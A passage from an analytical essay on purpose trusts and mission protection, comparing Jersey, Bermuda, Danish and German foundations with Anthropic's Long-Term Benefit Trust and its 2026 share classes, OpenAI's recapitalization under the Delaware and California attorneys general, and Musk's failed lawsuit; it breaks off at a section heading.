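The Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984 requires the deed of a noncharitable purpose trust to provide for an enforcer, and for a replacement whenever the post is empty. A trustee cannot also be the enforcer. The trustee or the enforcer may ask the Royal Court to substitute another purpose. The grounds for doing so largely copy the English ones for charities, including the widest. The new purpose must be consistent with the settlor's original intention.

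The Jersey court can also approve a broader rearrangement of the purposes if it is suitable or expedient and fits the settlor's intention and the spirit of the gift. Before making either kind of order, the court must give anyone with a material interest in the trust a chance to be heard. In Jersey, Ana's trustee could apply if the fund had grown far beyond what one bakery could use. A Delaware petition on that ground would probably fail. Jersey comes closest of the three to controlled revision because its law specifies who can apply, limits the grounds and requires any change to fit the settlor's intention.

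Bermuda's Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, as amended in 1998, sets looser grounds for changing a trust's purposes. The Supreme Court may approve a scheme that varies the purposes "if it thinks fit", on the application of the settlor (unless the deed excludes this), a trustee or a person the deed appoints to apply. Applicants need not show that the original purpose has failed, so the settlor's protection depends on how cautious the judge is.

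But Bermuda has the strictest rules of these places for enforcers who fail to act. The appointed person, the settlor, a trustee or anyone the court considers to have a sufficient interest can apply for an order to enforce the trust. If the attorney general satisfies the court that none of them is able and willing to apply, the attorney general can apply instead. So if Dora did nothing about the frozen dough, the attorney general could eventually step in, as for a charity, though officials with small staffs may seldom learn of a private trust's difficulties.

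### Foundations that own companies

In Denmark and Germany, founders have long used foundations to control large businesses. Such a foundation is a legal person with no owners or members. It holds its own property, and its board must follow a charter that the founder wrote. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has about three-quarters of the votes but little more than a quarter of the shares.

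Denmark has a separate law for commercial foundations, last rewritten in 2014, and a public body, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them. The founder gives up the property permanently and cannot later rewrite the charter as an owner could. The board can propose amendments, but they need the authority's consent. Officials have traditionally been most cautious about changing the purpose clause, and have looked for a change of circumstances that made the clause impossible to carry out or plainly unsuitable. The authority can also remove board members who seriously neglect their duties, without waiting for a private person to sue.

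The Carlsberg Foundation is an example of how the system works for a term about control. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the foundation in 1876 to support science, and it later became the owner of his brewery. Its charter required it to hold more than half of the company's share capital, which limited how much new capital the company could raise. In 2007 the foundation obtained a charter change that let it hold a much smaller share of the capital as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The next year the company issued new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control, and its scientific purpose did not change.

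Hershey's trustees had no such procedure in 2002, so the attorney general had to improvise a lawsuit. A Danish board with a charter like Carlsberg's knows in advance that it needs approval and whom to ask. The drawback is that officials decide, and they may defer too much to a large employer. The board usually knows far more about the company than they do, and the public may hear little of the argument before the decision.

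The foundation behind Zeiss, the German optical company, has a more detailed founding document. The physicist Ernst Abbe, Carl Zeiss's business partner, set it up in Jena in 1889 and gave it his share of the business. Besides governing the use of profits, his 1896 statute gave employees rights that were unusual at the time and capped the highest salaries at a multiple of the average worker's pay. The foundation owned the optical works directly, and later the Schott glassworks, so both businesses were legally part of the foundation and liable for each other's debts.

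That arrangement became hard to run as the businesses grew. A reform in 2004 turned each business into a joint-stock company wholly owned by the foundation. This separated their liabilities and gave them ordinary company boards, while the foundation concentrated on its role as owner and on funding science. The statute still forbids the foundation to sell its shares in the two companies. The reformers replaced much of Abbe's detailed organisation but kept the ownership it was meant to secure.

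Under German law, the governing body of a foundation can change its purpose only on limited grounds, broadly that the foundation can no longer fulfil the purpose in a lasting way or that the purpose endangers the public good. The state's supervisory authority must approve the change. The ministers responsible for science in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia form the Zeiss foundation's administration, so members of a state government help run a body that the state also supervises. The ministers have no shares to profit from, but some of their voters work for the foundation's companies.

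### Patagonia, and the gap that remains

American founders who want something like a Danish foundation have turned to purpose trusts. Morris Nichols reports that these trusts have become more popular in recent years, particularly for keeping a business under long-term stewardship. The best-known example is Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, about 2 per cent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's dividends on environmental causes.

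The trust holds only 2% of the equity, but it can decide who sits on the company's board and whether the company may change its charter. It has no financial reason to sell, because the money goes elsewhere. A trust of this kind also has a protector, who may be able to replace trustees, veto their decisions or go to court to enforce the purpose, depending on the deed. The Chouinard family said it would guide the trust by electing and overseeing its leaders.

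This arrangement may work well while the family is committed and agrees. But a private deed governs the protector and the trustees, and the public announcement left out who could amend the purpose and what would happen if both the protector and the trustees wanted to abandon it. A Danish board in that position would have to persuade the Business Authority. A purpose trust has an equivalent outside check only if the deed or the governing state's law provides one. The customers and environmental groups who care most about Patagonia's mission would probably be in the same position as Ana's villagers.

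In Delaware, a purpose trust over shares can last as long as a charity, but no attorney general enforces it, and its deed can reserve enforcement to one person who owes no fiduciary duty. A court can revise the trust's purpose only in extreme cases, and the deed can override even that power. Such a trust can therefore lack the safeguards that helped to justify letting charities last indefinitely.

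## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can change it

The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust that holds company shares, so no public official has a duty to defend it. Its lawyers wrote a procedure for changing it, which matters more than the default rules in the Delaware Code. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, when the company was private and had five directors. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public, after creating new classes of shares that changed who holds most of the votes.

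### Why the company added a trust

Anthropic gave its reasons in the 2023 announcement. Shareholders elect and remove the directors of an ordinary company, only shareholders can sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. All of this pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can negotiate contracts with the company, but members of the public whom a dangerous AI system might harm cannot. Anthropic expected AI's effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, to be unusually large. Anthropic's status as a PBC lets its directors weigh the public's interests but gives the public no power over them.

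Anthropic wanted the trust to supply some of that power as "a different kind of stockholder", one that elects directors but has no financial stake. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in daily business, but suggested they could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival then reached the market first.

The documents for Anthropic's first investment round in 2021 included an earlier version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. The company used the time to look for weaknesses in the design, and spent a year searching for trustees. After its third round, it replaced the committee with the trust, which it called an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

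### The trustees and their powers

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They write that five voting trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which carries almost no claim on profits but lets them elect directors. The trustees could elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware law and within reach of its courts.

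The trust's purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic balances profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly and with the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty does not require them to put safety above everything else. A trustee who let a risky release go ahead could plausibly claim to have struck the balance, and a court would have trouble showing otherwise. The judge in *Astor* made a similar complaint about purposes too vague to supervise.

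Apart from electing directors, the trustees have modest powers. The company must give them advance notice of certain major decisions, but the 2023 accounts do not mention a right to veto them. The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit.

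Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. In January 2026 Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, as a new trustee, and published a farewell from Robinson. Shah was still chair that October.

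One-year terms let trustees quickly drop a passive colleague, but they also make it easy to drop a stubborn one, since a trustee who wants to stay must please the other four every year. In that respect, the trust resembles the self-electing foundation boards that donors' advocates accuse of drifting from donors' intent, although the trust's founders still work at the company and can speak up.

The agreement lets two parties enforce the trust, as section 3556 of the Delaware code permits. They are Anthropic and any group of shareholders that has held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have an obvious motive to sue if the trustees sacrifice too much profit, but a weak one if the trustees sacrifice too little. Some shareholders may care enough about the mission to sue anyway, but they would need to find enough others to reach the required stake.

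### Three ways to amend it

The trust agreement, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and the main agreements between the company and the trust originally shared one set of amendment rules. Morley and colleagues list three routes for changes that could materially alter the trust or its rights. One allowed the trustees and the shareholders to agree on a change. Another allowed the trustees and the company's directors to do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That limit makes sense because otherwise the trustees could elect the directors whose consent they needed.

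The third route let a supermajority of shareholders make the change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called it a failsafe that protected shareholders against the trustees' actions. The required majority would grow over time, because experience would reduce the need for changes and more powerful technology would make commitment more important. Anthropic said it wanted to stop people from getting round the trust when the stakes were high, but doubted that anyone could get such a novel design right on the first attempt.

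Neither account gave the size of the supermajority, but the certificate of incorporation did. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) records that amending the trust's provisions required 75 per cent of voting power until November 2025. A language model checked this entry against the source and marked it only partly right. The 75 per cent was one of two alternatives, and the other depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. The 75 per cent also excluded non-voting preferred shares and the Class T shares, so it was not three-quarters of the whole company. The alternative may have been easier to meet if the founders and the main investors agreed. Since the lawyers expected the requirement to rise, a higher figure presumably applied after November 2025.

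These thresholds concerned changes to the trust. They did not govern ordinary shareholder business, such as the election of directors outside the trust's control.

A supermajority might also have needed the board's help. Under Delaware's general rule, directors must propose an amendment to a company's certificate before shareholders can vote on it. If that rule applied to the failsafe, directors elected by the trust could have blocked an amendment by not proposing it. The failsafe would work as its drafters described only if the documents let shareholders start the process themselves or required the directors to hold a vote.

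### Five classes of shares

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing on 1 June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
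| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company organised by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |

Class F is a single share, held by the founders, whose voting weight adjusts to the number of other votes. If the Class A shares carried 10 billion votes, the founders' share would carry about 10.04 billion. If the company then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would rise to about 11.04 billion votes. The founders can therefore sell their Class A shares or let the company issue new ones without losing control of general votes. At the end of September 2026 they together held about 1.7 billion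 Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, though some of its figures include share options.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share, although some decisions need more. Four founders who agree can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Founders can vote their own Class A shares differently from the Class F share.

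The founders' share gives its holder no say over the Class T directors. On a seven-seat board, the trust would elect at least four directors, and Founder LLC could normally decide the other three. If the trust had filled three seats and stockholders another three, the last seat would have to be a Class T seat, because the trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats under the filing. The trust is not guaranteed a majority of the directors in office, so the board would be split evenly until the trustees filled that seat.

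The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The trustees still elect the Class T directors. In October, a separate safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

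### Whether the terms changed before the sale

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* described a draft of the filing in September, in which a majority vote of the seven co-founders directed a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The version published in October and the revised and final prospectuses kept that figure. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, mainly to add third-quarter results and a missing table of contractual obligations, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. The division of power between the founders and the trust thus stayed the same in outline.

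The shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The buyers own a large part of the company's value, but they can't outvote the founders on general matters or elect the trust's directors.

### What happens when a class disappears

The founders' share can end without anyone amending the trust. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, subject to conditions in the prospectus. The company then takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

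The trust would keep its right to elect most of the directors, and the Class A shareholders would elect the rest. Reuters adds that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one year's election gains only about a third of the seats. A buyer could not win a majority of Anthropic's board while the trust elected most of the directors. Staggered terms would matter most if the Class T share no longer existed, because a buyer would then need to win elections in two different years to gain a majority.

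The drafters also planned for the loss of Class T. Even if someone with no duty to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the filing's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". They would remain directors of a PBC, though perhaps no independent body would be choosing them. If Class T had lapsed and the founders' share still existed, the founders would presumably decide the election of every director.

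A PBC can amend its stated purpose. Under Delaware's default rule, the board must propose a change to the certificate and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate requires more. While both special shares exist, a change under that rule would need the support of both the board, most of which the trust elects, and the founders, who have 50.1 per cent of the votes. If Class T disappeared, the founders could elect the directors who proposed the change and then approve it themselves. Losing the trust would therefore weaken the mission's protection even if the mission's wording did not change.

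### Who can overrule the trust now

The 2023 failsafe dates from before the company had a founders' share. Once a single share carries more than half of the general votes, the size of a supermajority matters less than which votes count towards it. If ending the trust still took 75 per cent and the founders' share counted, its 50.1 per cent would leave the founders needing another 24.9 percentage points, or almost exactly half of the remaining votes. If the share did not count, the founders would have only their own Class A shares and would depend much more on outside investors.

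Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, went through the filing in detail and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. This would explain why Anthropic gave employees a class of shares with no economic value and a vote on only a few matters. The cover of the S-1 does not list those matters, and the press accounts do not give the required majorities. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, separate from those of the founders' share. The safest reading is that the founders cannot change the trust with their 50.1 per cent alone and also need the employees' vote. The exact majority remains unclear, as does whether outside shareholders or trustees can change the trust another way.

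If Mowshowitz is right, the employees would have an important role. They know more about the company's models than outside investors do, and many joined because of its mission. But most also have a financial interest in its success, and they ultimately report to the founders. An employee who thought the trustees were right to block a release would have to vote against management. A secret ballot might help, but employees would still know that a lower share price could cost them money.

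The override could also affect the trustees even if no one uses it. If they expect the founders and employees to vote together, they have reason to avoid choosing directors whom the founders strongly oppose. The trust's practical independence then depends on how hard it would be to win the employees' votes, which the trustees may not know until they try.

### Powerless, or usefully restrained

Zach Stein-Perlman doubted the trust's strength before these classes existed. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that the company had not published the details. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. Because Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety ahead of profit, he thought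 Anthropic had to show that the trust could make a difference when the two conflicted.

"Powerless" is probably too strong, as the "maybe" in his title allows. A president's veto is still useful when a legislature can override it, because assembling the votes takes time and may fail. Similarly, trustees could replace a director before their opponents had organised a vote. They could also make shareholders publicly defend removing a safety body, which might embarrass a company that promotes its commitment to safety. His demand for details still matters, because the strength of these obstacles depends on the exact majority required, who may call the vote, and whether the trustees' decisions stand while it is pending.

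In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, see the override as a strength. They study companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for a mission. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to resist founders, investors and employees. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much and damage their own mission.

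Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost more market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

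In 2022 Unilever gave Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories that Israel controls. Ben & Jerry's directors had decided to stop sales in those territories because they thought them inconsistent with the company's mission, but the resulting arrangement made the sales harder to stop. Fried and Reiter call the danger of harming both investors and the mission "Ben & Jerry's risk". They find the same pattern in the OpenAI nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. He returned after most of the staff threatened to leave.

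Anthropic's designers reduced this risk, they argue, by adding a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it elected. They expect the threat to deter the trustees from acting recklessly, and investors can use the switch if the threat fails. They predict that future companies with such guardians will copy the kill switch.

Two failures are thin evidence for a general rule, especially since public fights attract more attention than guardians who quietly succeed. Unilever also lost part of its value because investors disliked its failed bid for GSK's consumer-health business in the same period. The outcome in Israel shows the limits of the directors' power as much as its excess, since Unilever made the deal over their objections. A stronger board might have protected the mission as its members understood it.

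The Danish foundations are a harder comparison for Fried and Reiter. The Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have controlled companies with outside investors for decades, and those investors cannot vote the foundations out. The likely difference is that a Danish foundation owns a large part of its company, so it loses money along with the other shareholders when it makes a foolish decision. It also needs official consent to change its charter. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable financial stake. This supports Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians with nothing to lose, but it also suggests remedies that would not let investors end the mission, such as supervision by a public body.

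Their defence is also weaker if the founders and employees now hold the switch. The switch was attractive because it protected investors who could not otherwise control the trustees. Public investors bought their shares knowing they would have at most 49.9 per cent of the general votes. The founders manage the company, and an independent board exists to oversee managers. If the founders can remove that oversight with their employees' help, the switch protects investors only when the founders want what the investors want.

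Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He is not sure the trust would then do much for safety, because it looks to him like a body for good governance. The first five trustees partly support his view. Christiano ran an AI alignment research organisation, and Matheny led a research institute with a strong interest in national security, but Bahl and Shah came from global health and development. People with that background may be good at choosing competent directors but still find it hard to judge whether a model is safe to release.

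### Compared with cy-près

Cy-près requires a legal reason, an outside decider and a substitute related to the original purpose. The three routes for changing the trust that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 required only consent. No one had to show that the trust's purpose had become impossible, unlawful or wasteful. Shareholders could vote to end the trust because AI had turned out less dangerous than expected or because a safety measure had cost them money, and either vote would have the same effect.

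No judge or official had to approve the change either. The trustees came closest to being outside decision-makers, when their consent was necessary. They are legally independent of the company and must use their powers for the trust's purpose, so they could not properly give their consent in exchange for some unrelated benefit. But the right to enforce that duty belongs to the company and its shareholders, who might be the ones asking for the change. In the Buck case, the attorney general and the forty-six objectors kept the trial going from opposite sides, but if Anthropic's trustees, directors and founders all agreed, there might be nobody to bring a case.

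The published routes for changing the trust also did not require a new purpose to be close to the old one. The trustees' duty would restrain them to some degree, and the company's certificate would still commit it to a public benefit. A shareholder supermajority had no such duty and could replace the original purpose with a narrower one or leave the trust with nothing to do. By contrast, when Zacaroli revised Farrer's fund, he had to explain how reducing the national debt was close to the original purpose of paying it off.

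The override that Mowshowitz describes also appears to work by votes. A requirement for broad agreement has advantages over a test of the reasons for a change. Lawyers can't stretch a voting threshold the way they might stretch the word "impracticable", and it does not depend on a judge's opinion of AI safety. A listed company must also hold shareholder votes in the open, with a public document explaining the proposal, which would give critics warning of a change but no right to stop it.

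Anthropic's 2023 design raised the threshold for shareholders to change the trust as it grew older. This runs against most of the history of dead-hand control, including Mill's protected period and the rule against perpetuities, which both loosen a founder's terms with time. The company expected experience to reveal the early mistakes, after which stability would matter more. That may be right for the mechanics of electing directors, which a few years of use can test. It is less convincing for the mission, because the trust's most important decision may concern a technology that did not exist when shareholders could most easily correct the trust.

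## OpenAI's charitable mission and the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can both enforce OpenAI's charitable mission, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California. Anthropic's trust has no public official to enforce it. When OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control of the business, both attorneys general could object. They negotiated over the plan for more than a year, and no judge ruled on the result.

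### Why a charity must keep to its stated purpose

A nonprofit corporation owns its property itself, and its directors run it under a founding document called the articles or certificate of incorporation. But California's courts treat everything a purely charitable corporation owns as if it were in a charitable trust for the purposes in its articles, even if donors attached no terms to their gifts.

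In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), Presiding Justice Kaus applied this rule to a corporation that had run a Catholic hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. By 1971 the hospital was in financial difficulty, and its board leased it to a commercial operator for 25 years. The rent was at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million from the third year. The board planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in the east and south of the city. The attorney general objected that the corporation held its assets mainly to run a hospital.

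The trial court upheld the lease, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Kaus found that the corporation could do many other things as long as it kept running a hospital. Its articles never mentioned clinics, and it had told the tax authorities that it ran a hospital and asked the public for donations on that basis. He was willing to assume that the clinics were a worthy cause, but he thought this was irrelevant. If the board gave up the hospital, it would also lose the assets.

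The court also struck down the board's promise to pay $200 a month to every sister over 70 in the religious order connected with the hospital, including those who had never worked there. The rule therefore limits payments to a charity's insiders as well as which good causes it can adopt.

The board claimed that its articles already allowed the change and did not ask for cy-près, so the judges never considered whether running a hospital had become impracticable. Their ruling did not preserve the hospital for long. According to UNLV's *Nonprofit and Public Entities*, it merged with another hospital in 1985, and its old building closed in 1989.

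In Delaware, the directors of a charitable corporation owe duties to its mission and to the public it serves. The attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervision law also covers nonprofits from other states that hold assets in California. Unlike the March of Dimes, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its directors could not safely give up control while either attorney general objected.

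### From capped profits to a new company

OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems generally smarter than humans, "benefits all of humanity". In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. It capped their returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, identifies two other safeguards: the nonprofit had undisputed control of the business, and managers had to put safety ahead of profit.

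In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The plan would reportedly also remove the profit caps. The company explained that building AGI would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, conducted his own.

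Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit should at least receive a proper price for giving up control. Buyers usually pay more for a stake that lets them run a company than for one that does not. Weissman thought this premium was worth at least $30 billion in OpenAI's case, according to The Markup (2025). He also doubted that the nonprofit's board had any real authority over the business.

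On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Eight days later AI researchers and legal and financial experts, including three Nobel laureates, sent both attorneys general an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking them to stop the restructuring. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

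By then, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI had changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. But in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged them to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had plainly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

OpenAI gave Bonta formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. His office and the nonprofit agreed on a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October. The next day Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" and the deal closed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

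### What the attorneys general required

The California Department of Justice (2025) published a memorandum of 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's announcement lists eight commitments, most of which overlap with California's. The Foundation exercises control through a special class of shares, Class N.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How it is enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and cannot change it without the Foundation's written approval. | The Foundation can refuse approval. Bonta can sue the Foundation under the memorandum. |
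| Safety | On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A Foundation committee can halt a release, even one that the risk thresholds would permit. | The company's certificate binds its directors, and a contract with the Foundation gives the committee an effective right of approval. |
| Board appointments | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. | The Foundation uses the votes attached to its Class N shares. |
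| Later changes | California must have 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware must have advance notice of significant changes in governance. | Bonta can sue over missing notice. Delaware's announcement names no procedure. |

The California memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute between them. The public cannot sue under the memorandum. In Delaware, Jennings would presumably have to rely on her general powers over charities if OpenAI broke its commitments.

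The safety term is stricter than anything published about Anthropic's trustees, who have to balance the mission against profit. OpenAI's directors may not consider profit at all on safety questions. But somebody has to decide which questions concern safety, and the company might see releasing a model a month early as an ordinary commercial decision. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

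The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Bonta could not veto such a plan, but he would normally get 21 days' notice, during which he could decide whether to sue. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count until it includes all the material facts.

The two boards can also overlap almost completely. Delaware and California required only that, by late October 2026, two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. If all the others served on both, most of the Foundation's directors would be overseeing themselves. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

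In California, changes to the company's mission require notice, but changes to the Foundation's mission are not on the list. The memorandum provides only that the Foundation's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", so a later amendment would not clearly breach it. *Queen of Angels* would still make it hard for the Foundation to spend its existing assets on a different purpose.

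### Whether the purpose changed

The Foundation kept its mission and gave the same one to the company. On paper, only the means changed, namely the form of the business and the way it shares profits.

OpenAI's 2024 plan was much closer to the hospital's lease. The hospital's board wanted to hand it to a commercial operator and spend the proceeds on other good works. Similarly, OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control of the AI business in return for assets it could spend on charity. A charity that only makes grants can do little to ensure that somebody else's AGI benefits humanity, so the attorneys general were right to treat control as more than an administrative detail.

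It is harder to say whether the profit caps were part of the purpose. They were meant to keep a few investors from taking most of the wealth AGI might create, and benefiting all of humanity could reasonably include sharing that wealth. OpenAI could answer that it never promised any particular method of sharing, and that a large stake in a richer company may give the Foundation more to distribute. The mission is broad enough to support both arguments. Kaus could compare a hospital with a clinic, but a judge would find it much harder to decide which ownership structure best serves humanity.

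The original plan would probably have changed OpenAI's charitable purpose, but the October settlement probably changed only the means of pursuing it. No court appears to have tested either view. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions cy-près, equitable deviation or court approval. Under deviation, a judge would have asked whether the old structure had become impracticable or wasteful, and OpenAI's need for capital might have been enough to show that it had. The attorneys general could decline to object without making any such finding.

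### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million before leaving in 2018, sued in February 2024. He accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of stealing a charity and enriching themselves (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that his donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and that he had pressed for a for-profit arm himself and tried to control it.

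OpenAI (2026) gave its version of the procedural history in a pretrial brief. Musk originally made 26 claims. Three were derivative, meaning that he was suing on the nonprofit's behalf to recover money for it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those three because he lacked standing to bring them. By April 2026, four claims against OpenAI were ready for trial, including one for breach of charitable trust, which Musk could bring as a donor alleging a wrong to himself.

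In January 2026 he sought more than $100 billion for himself from the OpenAI nonprofit, the charity he said he was defending. On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he asked for the gains to go to the nonprofit instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring, and retain jurisdiction over product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI answered that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit was the kind the judge had already dismissed. It added that under California law only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these.

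After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took about 90 minutes on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's findings at once and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the first two counts as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

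The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit entity, but the jury did not have to decide whether to believe them.

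Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times described an appeal as already before that court, but that appeal comes from a separate case in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The charity claims are over unless Musk wins an appeal in this case.

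Time limits on lawsuits make it hard for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually, because they have little evidence of harm at the first step and may miss the deadline if they wait for more. According to OpenAI's brief, Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings and not the 2025 transaction. This did not help Musk, because earlier wrongs were more likely to fall outside the time limit. Musk was also a poor representative of donors in general, since by then he ran a competitor.

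A dissenting director might have a better chance in court. Kaus had followed a 1964 decision about a college of osteopathy whose trustees wanted to turn it into an ordinary medical school. According to Lexplug's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, California's Supreme Court let a minority of the trustees sue the majority and held that the attorney general was not the only person who could enforce a charitable trust. The rule may apply differently to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation. If it does apply, a Foundation director with no seat on the company's board would be an obvious person to sue under it.

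### Weiss's doubts about the safeguards

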